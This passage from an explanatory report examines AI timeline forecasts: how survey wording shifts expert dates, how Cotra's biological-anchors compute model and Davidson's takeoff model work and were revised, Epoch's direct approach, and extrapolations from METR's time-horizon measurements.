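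The two groups also disagree about dates further off, which caution about the near future alone would not explain. For the job of retail salesperson, the median respondent who named probabilities gave a 90% chance of automation by 2073. More than 85% of those who named years put the 90% point earlier than that. No one has shown what makes people reluctant to give high probabilities as well as willing to give low ones.

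AI Impacts uses both wordings in every round because it knows the wording affects the answers, and it lists this inconsistency among the survey's main weaknesses. Neither wording is obviously better. If the survey had used only one, readers would have seen either 2040 or 2057 without knowing that the other wording gives a different year.

The forecast date moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 regardless of how the question was worded. Even the wording that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, which was shorter than the combined figure from 2022.

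### All tasks, or all occupations

Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a much bigger difference in 2023, moving the pooled date from 2047 to 2116. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called this the weirdest part of the exercise. Together, the two dates imply that machines could do everything better than people, including AI research, for several generations while things somehow stayed normal. He suspects that respondents chose not to think about it very hard. That may be so, but each respondent answered only one of the two questions. Someone who had to answer both might have noticed the conflict and changed one of the dates.

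Questions were again assigned at random, so the gap between the HLMI and FAOL answers can't be explained by gloomier people answering the question about occupations. The gap also appears in the raw answers, so curve fitting and pooling didn't cause it. Among people who named years, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among people who named probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

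Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that instruction cannot explain much of the gap either.

The preceding questions are a more promising explanation. Grace and colleagues first asked the FAOL group when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Each person then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimated when that would happen, before giving a date for all occupations. Someone who has just decided that machines won't be able to replace, say, a midwife for 90 years can hardly answer 25 years for all occupations. The HLMI group didn't do this exercise and may not have thought about the hardest tasks.

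If the HLMI group overlooked the difficult cases, their date is probably too early. But people who have just searched for the hardest job may exaggerate its difficulty. A future survey could test whether the order matters by having half of the HLMI group name the hardest task first. Grace and colleagues mention the order as one of several possible causes, and their data can't separate it from the others.

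Respondents may also see an occupation as more than the sum of its tasks, in which case the gap would reflect a real difference in their views of the two events, not just the wording. Their estimates of how far their own fields had already come gave a median of 19 years to human level, much closer to the HLMI date. Portfolio reports that after the 2024 round the surveyors still could not explain the gap, beyond suggesting that the definitions and wording play some part.

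### Adamczewski's single forecast

To get one date instead of two, Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, giving each question equal weight. He also replaced the gamma curves with his own and took the median of the curves instead of the mean.

| Curve (2023 answers) | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
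| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the published method gives 2110 for FAOL, six years earlier than the paper.)

On these numbers, the median expert thinks full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. Adamczewski recommends quoting those two dates instead of the 50% year, so that readers see a range. He admits that "the median expert" is a loose phrase. Respondents were not asked about 2048 or 2103, and the person with the median estimate for one year may not have the median estimate for another.

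The range also leaves out a lot of disagreement among respondents. For 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 25% to 100%.

The 50% date moved from 2047 to 2073 almost entirely because Adamczewski merged the two questions. When he kept them apart, his other changes gave median years very similar to the published ones. The pooling rule mainly affects the late end, where the merged forecast reaches 80% seven years before the HLMI forecast does, even though half of its weight comes from people who gave much later dates. Under the published method, FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a minority who think it will take many centuries keep the average low. Using the median removes their effect once a majority is confident.

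Adamczewski has very high confidence that showing the range of responses is an improvement, high confidence in the new curves, and moderate confidence in the merger. He has very low confidence in using the median, which he chose mainly because it gives the same answer whether one pools probabilities or years. The FAOL answers give some reason to worry about the median, because for 2080 and 2100 they form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. If a group split almost evenly between the two, a few people changing their minds could swing the median from one cluster to the other, while the mean would barely move.

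The argument for merging the questions is that their definitions seem to describe the same event, or two events very close together. If so, the gap between the answers is an effect of wording. The surveyors already average over one such effect by combining the answers of people who named years with those of people who named probabilities, and it isn't clear why they should treat the occupations wording differently.

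Whatever the surveyors publish, people quote one date, nearly always the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for human-level AI, of which six gave only the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and one also gave the date for full automation of labor (FAOL). A reader of that literature would think that researchers expect full automation in the 2040s, when the same survey contains an answer seven decades later.

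However, nobody has established that respondents had the same event in mind when answering both questions. If they didn't, 2073 combines forecasts of two different events and isn't a forecast of either. Weighting the questions equally was also a choice. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so weighting by number of respondents would have made the date earlier. And if one of the questions is faulty, for instance because people overlook hard tasks, the error carries over into the merged date, which is the only number left.

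The argument from citations is a strong criticism of how people use the survey, but a weaker reason to replace two dates with one, because a writer can report both in a single sentence. The 69-year gap is also one of the survey's most important findings, since it shows how unsettled researchers' views are. AI Impacts again gave separate dates for the 2024 round.

### Taking the condition off LEAP's 2050

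LEAP's date needs different processing because the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Including the 20% chance that this doesn't happen moves the median from 2050 to about 2057, if the curve between the published points is a straight line. Assuming a constant yearly chance between those points gives 2056, so the choice of interpolation makes little difference. The unconditional curve has no 90% date because it reaches only 80% by the end of the century.

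The 80% and the 2050 are medians from two separate questions, which is the weak point. The answers of the three invented experts below have the same medians as the panel's.

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Ellen | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Farid | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 18% |

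Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the three overall forecasts is 18%. Ellen's answers account for much of the difference. She thinks current methods will either succeed soon or fail for the rest of the century, so her early conditional date applies only to a scenario she doesn't expect. If Dev and Ellen swapped their answers to the second question, the two medians would not change, but the overall median would rise to 45%.

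Real experts probably disagree less than these three, and people who think AGI is likely this century may well also expect it early, which would make 2057 somewhat too late. The Institute could settle this by multiplying each panelist's answers together before taking the median. Without that calculation, the conversion can't give an estimate much more precise than "the late 2050s."

### Forecasting what a panel will say

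Even the converted date is for a vote and not for AGI itself. The Institute's heading for the result says that most experts expect AGI before 2100, with a median of 2050, and leaves out the panel's agreement. An expert who answers the full question has to consider both the technology and the other panelists:

$$P(\text{agree})=P(\text{AGI})\,P(\text{agree}\mid\text{AGI})+P(\text{no AGI})\,P(\text{agree}\mid\text{no AGI})$$

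Suppose an expert is 94% sure that AGI will exist before 2100. She thinks the panel has an 85% chance of recognising it if it exists, and a 5% chance of announcing it by mistake if it doesn't. Her answer should be 80%, the same as the panel's median. Someone who trusts the panel completely and thinks AGI has an 80% chance of existing by then would give the same answer.

The vote could also come well after AGI arrives. Checking an AI against top professionals in every desk job would take a long time, and a panel could argue for years about particular jobs, such as actuary or court interpreter, after a system had met the standard. The panel could also agree too early if an impressive product came out shortly before the vote. Delay seems the greater risk with such a demanding definition, and if panelists allowed for it, they expect AGI itself earlier than the dates they gave.

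The Institute has a good reason for asking about a vote. No instrument measures whether AGI exists, so the forecasts can be scored only if there is an agreed procedure for deciding, and a vote provides one. But respondents may not understand that they are forecasting a vote.

LEAP's question on the speed of progress by 2030 asked panelists to predict their colleagues' verdict. The pseudonymous critic titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that many respondents probably gave their own probabilities instead, because the question was long and complicated and nothing reminded them of what they were forecasting. If some did and others didn't, the published average mixes two quantities that no one can separate afterwards.

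The Institute changed its report to match the question it had asked. It defended using questions that it can score later, and said the problem didn't affect its main findings. titotal would ask people directly how likely each level of progress is, and use separate questions for scoring. For AGI, that could mean asking each panelist for two dates: when the system will exist, and when the panel will vote that it does. The difference would be how long the panelist expects colleagues to take to recognize it.

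## Estimates from the computing power that human-level AI would need

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released a draft of *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* in 2020. Unlike survey answers, which come without reasons, the draft gave more than 200 pages of reasoning, and it included a computer model so that readers could try their own numbers. In the post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she warned that many inputs were still in flux and asked people not to share the main graphs on social media. The report still became the best-known AI timeline of the early 2020s.

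Cotra asked when a developer could afford the computing needed to train a "transformative model", a single AI whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. In the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described the effect of transformative AI as the world economy growing ten times faster. Her date is the year when someone could pay for the training run, which may come before anyone carries it out.

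Forecasters can measure computing power in single arithmetic operations, while "data" and "ideas" have no such unit. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* also gives a historical argument for using computing power in its summary of the report. Researchers had proposed many of the methods behind modern AI decades earlier, but those methods became competitive only when there was enough computing power to run them at scale.

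### What it takes to train a brain

Cotra relied on her colleague Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he judged that $10^{15}$ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does. His methods mostly produced estimates between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$.

That is the computing power needed to run a brain. The amount needed to train one depends on what counts as its training, and Cotra considered six answers, which she called anchors. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for her weights and medians. All the requirements assume 2020 algorithms.

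| Anchor | What the training run has to match | Weight | Median operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 5% | $10^{28}$ |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network that learns from feedback within seconds or minutes | 15% | $10^{32}$ |
| Genome | A network as fast as a brain, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% | $10^{33}$ |
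| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback over minutes to days | 30% | $3\times10^{34}$ |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback over days to decades | 20% | $10^{37}$ |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | $10^{41}$ |

The last 10% of the weight went to the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

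The lifetime anchor, the amount of computation a human brain performs by age 32, is the easiest to check. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain doing $10^{15}$ operations per second performs about $10^{24}$ in that time, only about three times what OpenAI had just used to train GPT-3. Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher than this, because machines that people design are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because a much lower figure would have implied that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, had a fair chance of being transformative.

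For evolution, Cotra assumed about $10^{21}$ ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. It sounds absurd, but she wanted a figure for what it costs to find intelligence by blind search. (Some later accounts give $10^{45}$ for this anchor instead of $10^{41}$.)

The three anchors in the middle carry 65% of the weight and need more explanation. Roughly,

$$C = F \times H \times D$$

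where $F$ is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much material as a person does in one second (for reading, three or four words). $D$ is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model. $H$ is the effective horizon length, meaning how many subjective seconds of material it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, $H$ is about one second. For a model that learns to run a company, one might have to wait months to see whether a change helped.

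Cotra put $F$ at about $10^{16}$, ten times the brain's rate. The short range of horizons is centred on about 32 seconds, so a requirement of $10^{32}$ operations implies around $3\times10^{14}$ training examples. Moving from the short range to the medium, or from the medium to the long, multiplies the requirement by about 300. Cotra said the horizon was her largest source of uncertainty, because nobody had a way to measure it.

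### When someone could afford it

Three trends then make the required computing affordable. Cotra assumed that the price of computing halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen a millionfold, and that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also assumed that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that differs by anchor.

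A rough reconstruction for 2050 combines these factors. She estimates that a dollar bought $10^{17}$ operations in 2020, and twelve halvings of the price raise that to $4\times10^{20}$. If the American economy is worth $50 trillion by 2050, the ceiling on spending is $500 billion, which buys $2\times10^{32}$ operations. Ten halvings of the requirement make each operation about a thousand times as effective, so the total is equivalent to $2\times10^{35}$ operations with 2020 algorithms. That covers the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors and most of the medium-horizon one, or a bit over half of the total weight.

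The full model gives an 8% probability of transformative AI before 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% before 2100. It crosses 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. She also thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because of obstacles such as regulation, and too low for late dates, because by then researchers would probably have found routes to transformative AI other than scaling up 2020 methods.

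### The move to 2040

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moves her median ten years earlier, to 2040. It gives a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

The most important reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model would only need to automate most of AI research, because speeding up that research would soon produce the other abilities. Automating one field is easier than automating all of them, and programming gives quick feedback, which made the short horizon more plausible. She had previously expected that a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that training it to do so would require long horizons. She now thought this efficiency could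 come later.

She also added an anchor for simply scaling language models up to roughly brain size. She corrected her 2020 price for computing, which had been nearly ten times too high. She had treated spending and research progress as fixed trends, but profitable AI would increase both. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, though it could have stalled, and AI systems had beaten some benchmarks sooner than forecasters expected.

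Cotra also saw some evidence for a later date. She was surprised that so few companies had built valuable products on language models (this was four months before ChatGPT). DeepMind's Chinchilla paper had also found that a model of a given size needs more training data than she had assumed, which meant a later date because she had set the model's size by comparison with the brain. Commenters objected that Chinchilla's method needed less computing power to reach any given level of performance, which should mean an earlier date. Both inferences are valid, because the effect on the forecast depends on whether the forecaster starts from the size of a brain or from what AI can already do. The second starting point seems more natural once AI can do something useful.

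### The arithmetic underneath

Most of this machinery reduces to one relation. If a training run needs $C_{\text{need}}$ operations, the largest run so far used $C_{\text{now}}$, and effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, then

$$\text{years left} = \frac{\ln(C_{\text{need}}/C_{\text{now}})}{\ln g}$$

Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them. An algorithm that gets the same result with a third of the operations has the same effect as tripling the hardware.

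As of September 2025, the largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates used $5\times10^{26}$ operations. If training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, $g$ is 15. At that rate, human-level AI is about 2.8 years away, in mid-2028, if it needs $10^{30}$ operations with current algorithms, and about 7.1 years away, in late 2032, if it needs $10^{35}$, a hundred thousand times as many.

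*Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) estimates that companies multiply their spending on training by about 2.5 each year, while each dollar buys 35% to 60% more computing power each year. Growth would be slower if spending stopped rising, because the computing power used for training would then grow only as fast as hardware got cheaper.

| Yearly growth | $g$ | Years to $10^{30}$ | Years to $10^{35}$ |
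|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5x, algorithms 3x | 15 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Spending flat (compute 1.4x), algorithms 3x | 4.2 | 5.3 | 13.3 |
| No growth in compute (no spare power), algorithms 3x | 3 | 6.9 | 17.4 |
| Spending flat, algorithms 1.7x | 2.4 | 8.8 | 22.0 |

The last row may be the most realistic picture of a long freeze in spending, because researchers need computing power for the experiments that improve algorithms.

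Nobody expects spending to stop growing all at once, though. Crox puts the first serious physical limit, energy, at about $10^{29}$ operations for a single run. Shortages of chips and data would follow at $10^{30}$, and delays in moving information around a data centre at $10^{31}$. At fivefold growth, the largest run would reach $10^{29}$ around the start of 2029. Crox thinks most of these limits will start to matter after 2030, when the cost of staying on trend approaches a trillion dollars. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also forecasts that compute scaling will start to slow in about four years.

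If $g$ is 15 until the start of 2029 and 4.2 afterwards, a requirement of $10^{30}$ is still 2.8 years away, but $10^{35}$ moves from 7.1 years to 10.4. A limit of this kind spreads the later part of a forecast over more years without changing the early part. Cotra's 2022 numbers follow the same pattern. A commenter calculated that they imply a chance of nearly 4% a year from 2036 to 2040 and only 1% a year in the 2040s, and thought the drop was too steep. Cotra replied that the boom in spending couldn't last, and that each year would add less once it ended. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that nobody can be confident it will end right around 2040.

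The relation also shows how much the choice of anchor affects the forecast date. An error of one order of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by 10 months if $g$ is 15, and by 2.5 years if $g$ is 2.5. The lower value of $g$ is roughly the product of Cotra's trends for the years after 2025. The lifetime and evolution anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, which puts their dates 33 years apart at her growth rate and 11 years apart at the recent rate.

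### Davidson's model of the takeoff

Cotra's growth rates don't depend on what AI can do. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added this feedback in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His model is a small simulated economy in which AI does whatever part of chip and algorithm design it can, so the next AI arrives sooner. Once AI can do about a fifth of tasks, investors "wake up" to its value and spending jumps.

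Davidson replaced the single threshold with a gradual increase in the share of tasks that AI can automate. AI counts as able to automate a task if using it would be profitable and an organisation could make the necessary adjustments within a year. He weighted tasks by what people earned from them in 2020. His central guess was that going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes a hundred times more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another ten thousand times. He put the requirement for full automation at $10^{36}$ operations with the algorithms of 2022.

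With these settings, AI can do everything by around 2040. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

Crox reran the model in February 2025 with two changes. The first raised the growth of effective compute from Davidson's figure of about 2.5x a year to about 12x, based on Epoch AI's measurements. This change alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. For the second, Crox guessed that the best AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. If about $10^{27}$ effective operations were already enough for that, then under Davidson's assumptions about how automation rises with compute, full automation would need only $2\times10^{32}$, about 5,000 times less than Davidson estimated.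 This change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. After allowing for a slowdown in spending, Crox settled on a mean of 2030, with an aggressive case of 2026 and a conservative case of 2035.

The first change is based on measurement, but the second is based on the 2.5% figure, which Crox admits is hard to ground in data. The second change also assumes that the top of the ramp is a fixed distance from the bottom, so that doing the easiest 2.5% of a researcher's job shows how far away the hardest 2.5% is. That assumption may be far off, and Crox says the gap could be twelve orders of magnitude instead of six.

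### The direct approach

In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI based their estimate on how well language models predict text, rather than on the brain. If a model's writing is indistinguishable from a scientist's over the length of a whole paper, the model can in effect do the scientist's job of writing that paper. The computing power needed to train that model is therefore an upper bound on what AI needs for such work, since other methods may need less.

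The calculation runs as follows. A model's prediction error on human text has a part that no model could remove, because people are unpredictable, and a remainder, $\varepsilon$, which shrinks as training grows. An ideal judge trying to tell the model's text from a person's gains about $\varepsilon$ units of evidence from each token (a word or piece of a word). To go from even odds to 99% confidence, the judge needs $\ln 99$, or 4.6 units, and so has to read

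$$k = \frac{4.6}{\varepsilon}$$

tokens. Human judges are less perceptive than ideal ones and need more text, by a factor that Barnett and Besiroglu call the slowdown.

If human judges need 50 times more text than an ideal judge, a model writing a 5,000-token article has to pass as human to the ideal judge for 100 tokens. On the curve that the Chinchilla paper fitted, this takes about $3\times10^{28}$ operations. If human judges need only 10 times more text, the model has to pass for 500 tokens, which takes about $10^{33}$. Because the model's error shrinks slowly with scale, doubling the length multiplies the computing needed by about 90. A fivefold disagreement about how perceptive people are therefore changes the estimate by a factor of about 35,000, or nearly four years at recent growth. Epoch AI's interactive version, which puts a probability distribution on each input, has a median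 of around 2033 for transformative AI.

This method has the advantage of starting from something researchers have measured in actual AI, but the measurement must be extremely precise. The Chinchilla paper put the irreducible error at 1.69, and when Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same data in 2024, they got 1.82. That difference is about fourteen times $\varepsilon$ in the second example, which is 0.009. The first example also requires about 1,000 trillion tokens of training text. One 2022 estimate, which a reader quoted under Cotra's update, put all the public text available for training at 3.2 trillion.

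### Whether brains say anything about dates

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, begins with a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that a brain does $10^{13}$ operations per second. He then extrapolated the growth of computing power and expected strong AI in about 2010. The hardware arrived in 2008, two years early, but strong AI did not follow.

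Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on three things: how much computing power there is, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind needs at each level of that knowledge. Only the first can be graphed reliably. He says "we know almost nothing" about the third, and ignorance of any one of the three is enough to ruin the forecast. He illustrates this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing today's minimum. He is also confident that a good enough designer could build a mind that uses less computing power than a brain, because neurons are slow and noisy and evolution had little time to refine general intelligence.

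Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Cotra. Moravec considered the computing power needed to run a brain but left out the computing power needed to train one, which her report is mostly about. She also didn't claim to know the third factor, and her guesses for it spanned thirteen orders of magnitude. But the wide range doesn't fully answer the criticism, because people quote the middle of the range, which is still a guess.

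Holden Karnofsky, who had commissioned work of this kind at Open Philanthropy, took a different view in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* on Cold Takes. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for putting rough limits on the date. If a developer could afford to repeat something like the whole of evolution this century, it would be surprising if AI took much longer than that. Setting such limits is the best use of the anchors, and it is much more modest than estimating a median. It supports "probably this century" but does little to distinguish 2035 from 2055.

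The weights are open to a similar complaint, since Cotra chose them by judgment and another careful person could have put 40% on short horizons. At least one reader who replaced every input in her spreadsheet with their own recalls getting a median of about 2030. Supporters see the ability to change the inputs as a strength. A reviewer of the draft compared it to a climate model, and argued that people who think the real bottleneck is data or anything else should enter that into the model instead of averaging its date with dates from elsewhere. Doing so helps people find out where they disagree, but it doesn't make the default date more credible.

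However, the weights mattered less than one might expect. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander reports that keeping only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the high and low anchors cancel out. The blogger nostalgebraist had already argued that a model with so many parts could depend on only one or two of them. He thought the main one was the assumption that computing keeps getting cheaper, and mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithms had very little basis.

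To test how much the trends matter, the Forecasting Research Institute replaced Cotra's forecasts of hardware prices, spending on the largest training runs and algorithmic efficiency with those of superforecasters from its 2022 tournament. The model's chance of transformative AI by 2030 fell from 8% to about 3%. The brain estimates and weights were unchanged, so the whole difference came from the growth rates. Given the superforecasters' record, it was reasonable in 2022 to take their answers as a sign that Cotra's growth rates were too high, but growth has since been faster than she assumed.

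### The inputs against the record

According to Alexander's retrospective, which draws on Crox's comparison, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, and it grew 10.7x. (Crox's figure for Davidson is lower, at 2.5x, which would make the error larger.) Their forecasts for spending and the price of computing were close. They expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by 30% a year, but it tripled each year. This accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale, which is the scale that matters for dates.

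Cotra said she spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who measured how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, which means the computing needed halved every 16 months and efficiency grew 1.7x a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she reasoned that researchers make faster progress on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than they would on something as broad as transformative AI. Her adjustment explains a bit under a third of the gap between her 30% a year and a tripling. The rest comes from the paper's 1.7x figure, which was already well below a tripling. According to Alexander, later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

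Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out another weakness in 2022. Cotra used single values for how fast algorithms would improve and computing prices would fall, and a probability distribution only for the computing power needed. Those rates turned out to be wrong, a possibility that her 8% probability by 2030 didn't account for.

With corrected growth rates, the old anchors give much earlier dates. Cotra's medium-horizon median was $3\times10^{34}$ operations with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year, five years of progress reduce this to about $1.2\times10^{32}$. Reaching that level from $5\times10^{26}$ in September 2025 would take 4.6 years with $g = 15$, which gives a date of spring 2030. If spending stops growing at the start of 2029, the date moves to the middle of 2031.

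Alexander counts a similar result from Crox's rerun as a success for the method because 2030 "matches the current vibes." This is weak support, because the people who share that view have been reading such forecasts for years and the predicted event hasn't happened. The record up to 2026 tests the growth rates, which people could have extrapolated without considering brains, but it has hardly tested the anchors.

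The exception is the lowest one, the lifetime anchor. A training run of $5\times10^{26}$ operations in 2025 was equivalent to about $10^{29}$ operations with 2020 algorithms, ten times this anchor's median, and transformative AI hasn't arrived. That counts against the anchor, unless the estimates of algorithmic progress are too high, which is possible because efficiency is much harder to measure than hardware. The short-horizon anchor is still a factor of about a thousand away. Alexander considers it already ruled out, because AI can do tasks that take people hours and still isn't AGI. But Cotra's horizon is the time it takes to get feedback during training, not the length of task a finished model can do, so a model trained to predict the next word, with a horizon of one second, may well write a program that would take a person all afternoon.

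Later forecasters have mostly kept Cotra's approach to projecting growth in compute, but they no longer use the brain to estimate how much compute is needed. The model that Lifland and colleagues use in 2026 still includes an estimate of the effective compute needed for an automated coder, but they base that estimate on the length of the coding tasks that existing AI can complete.

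## Estimates from the length of tasks AI can complete

The AI Futures Project bases its estimate on measurements by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, then works out a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Time horizons have grown so steadily since 2019 that forecasters extend the trend to tasks that take a person a month, a year or longer. This method requires no guess about the brain, but forecasters still have to decide how long a task an AI must manage before it counts as an automated coder, and assume the trend holds far beyond the longest tasks METR has tested.

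### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The team paid professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks and timed them, for a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no timed runs.

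Each AI model attempted every task about eight times, and software scored the results. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so the team fitted a falling curve for each model:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how sharply $p$ falls as $t$ increases. The 80% horizon is shorter than $h$ by a factor of $4^{1/\beta}$, which was between four and six for the models in the study.

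A model with a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour has a $\beta$ of about 0.86. It should therefore succeed at 20% of 25-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon would be under a minute and a half. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks than it has.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI runs. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. METR first estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at a little over two hours. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

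GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and recalculated the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
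|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two columns use mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line between them steeper. METR thinks the new task set is better but says the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

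### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon doubles every $D$ months, then

$$\text{months left}=D\times\log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{horizon needed}}{\text{horizon now}}\right)$$

The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in May 2026 METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 645 times as long, so the horizon would have to double 9.3 times to reach it.

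| 80% horizon needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | August 2028 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | Start of 2029 | Start of 2030 | September 2032 |

The forecast date depends less on the required task length than on the doubling time. Raising the required length from one year to three adds 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each doubling takes four months. A longer doubling time slows every remaining doubling, so moving from four months to seven delays the one-year horizon by 28 months.

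The starting date is also slightly uncertain. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally since 24 February, ten weeks before METR published its figure, and counting from then would make every date in the table ten weeks earlier.

Researchers have no agreed way to choose the task length. Kwa and colleagues picked a month, partly because a new employee starts to be useful after roughly that long. They expected AI to reach a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate, instead of 80%, in about mid-2029, or in 2027 if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued. The AI Futures Project says nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

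The choice of doubling time depends on whether the faster growth since 2024 will continue. The slower trend, measured from 2019, has quickly become outdated. In early 2026 the best 50% horizon was about five hours, and that trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by December. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher found their own forecasts from a month earlier much too conservative. Similarly, the LEAP panel's median forecasts in April and May for the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours, and Mythos Preview was already in that range before the survey closed.

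The case for a return to slower growth is that some of the recent speed may have come from a boost that companies can't repeat. They went from using little to using a lot of computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a company's total computing power, the amount used for it can grow only as fast as the total.

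### Two ways the trend could steepen

The AI Futures Project gets earlier dates than those in the table because its model allows two kinds of acceleration. One is that each doubling of the horizon can take less time than the last. If AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite, and doubling at a fixed rate would never get it there. It also seems plausible that going from one-year to two-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks.

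A simple version makes each doubling 10% quicker than the one before. Starting from four months, $n$ doublings take

$$4\times\frac{1-0.9^{\,n}}{0.1}\ \text{months}$$

The one-year horizon then arrives in June 2028 instead of June 2029. The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in September 2029.

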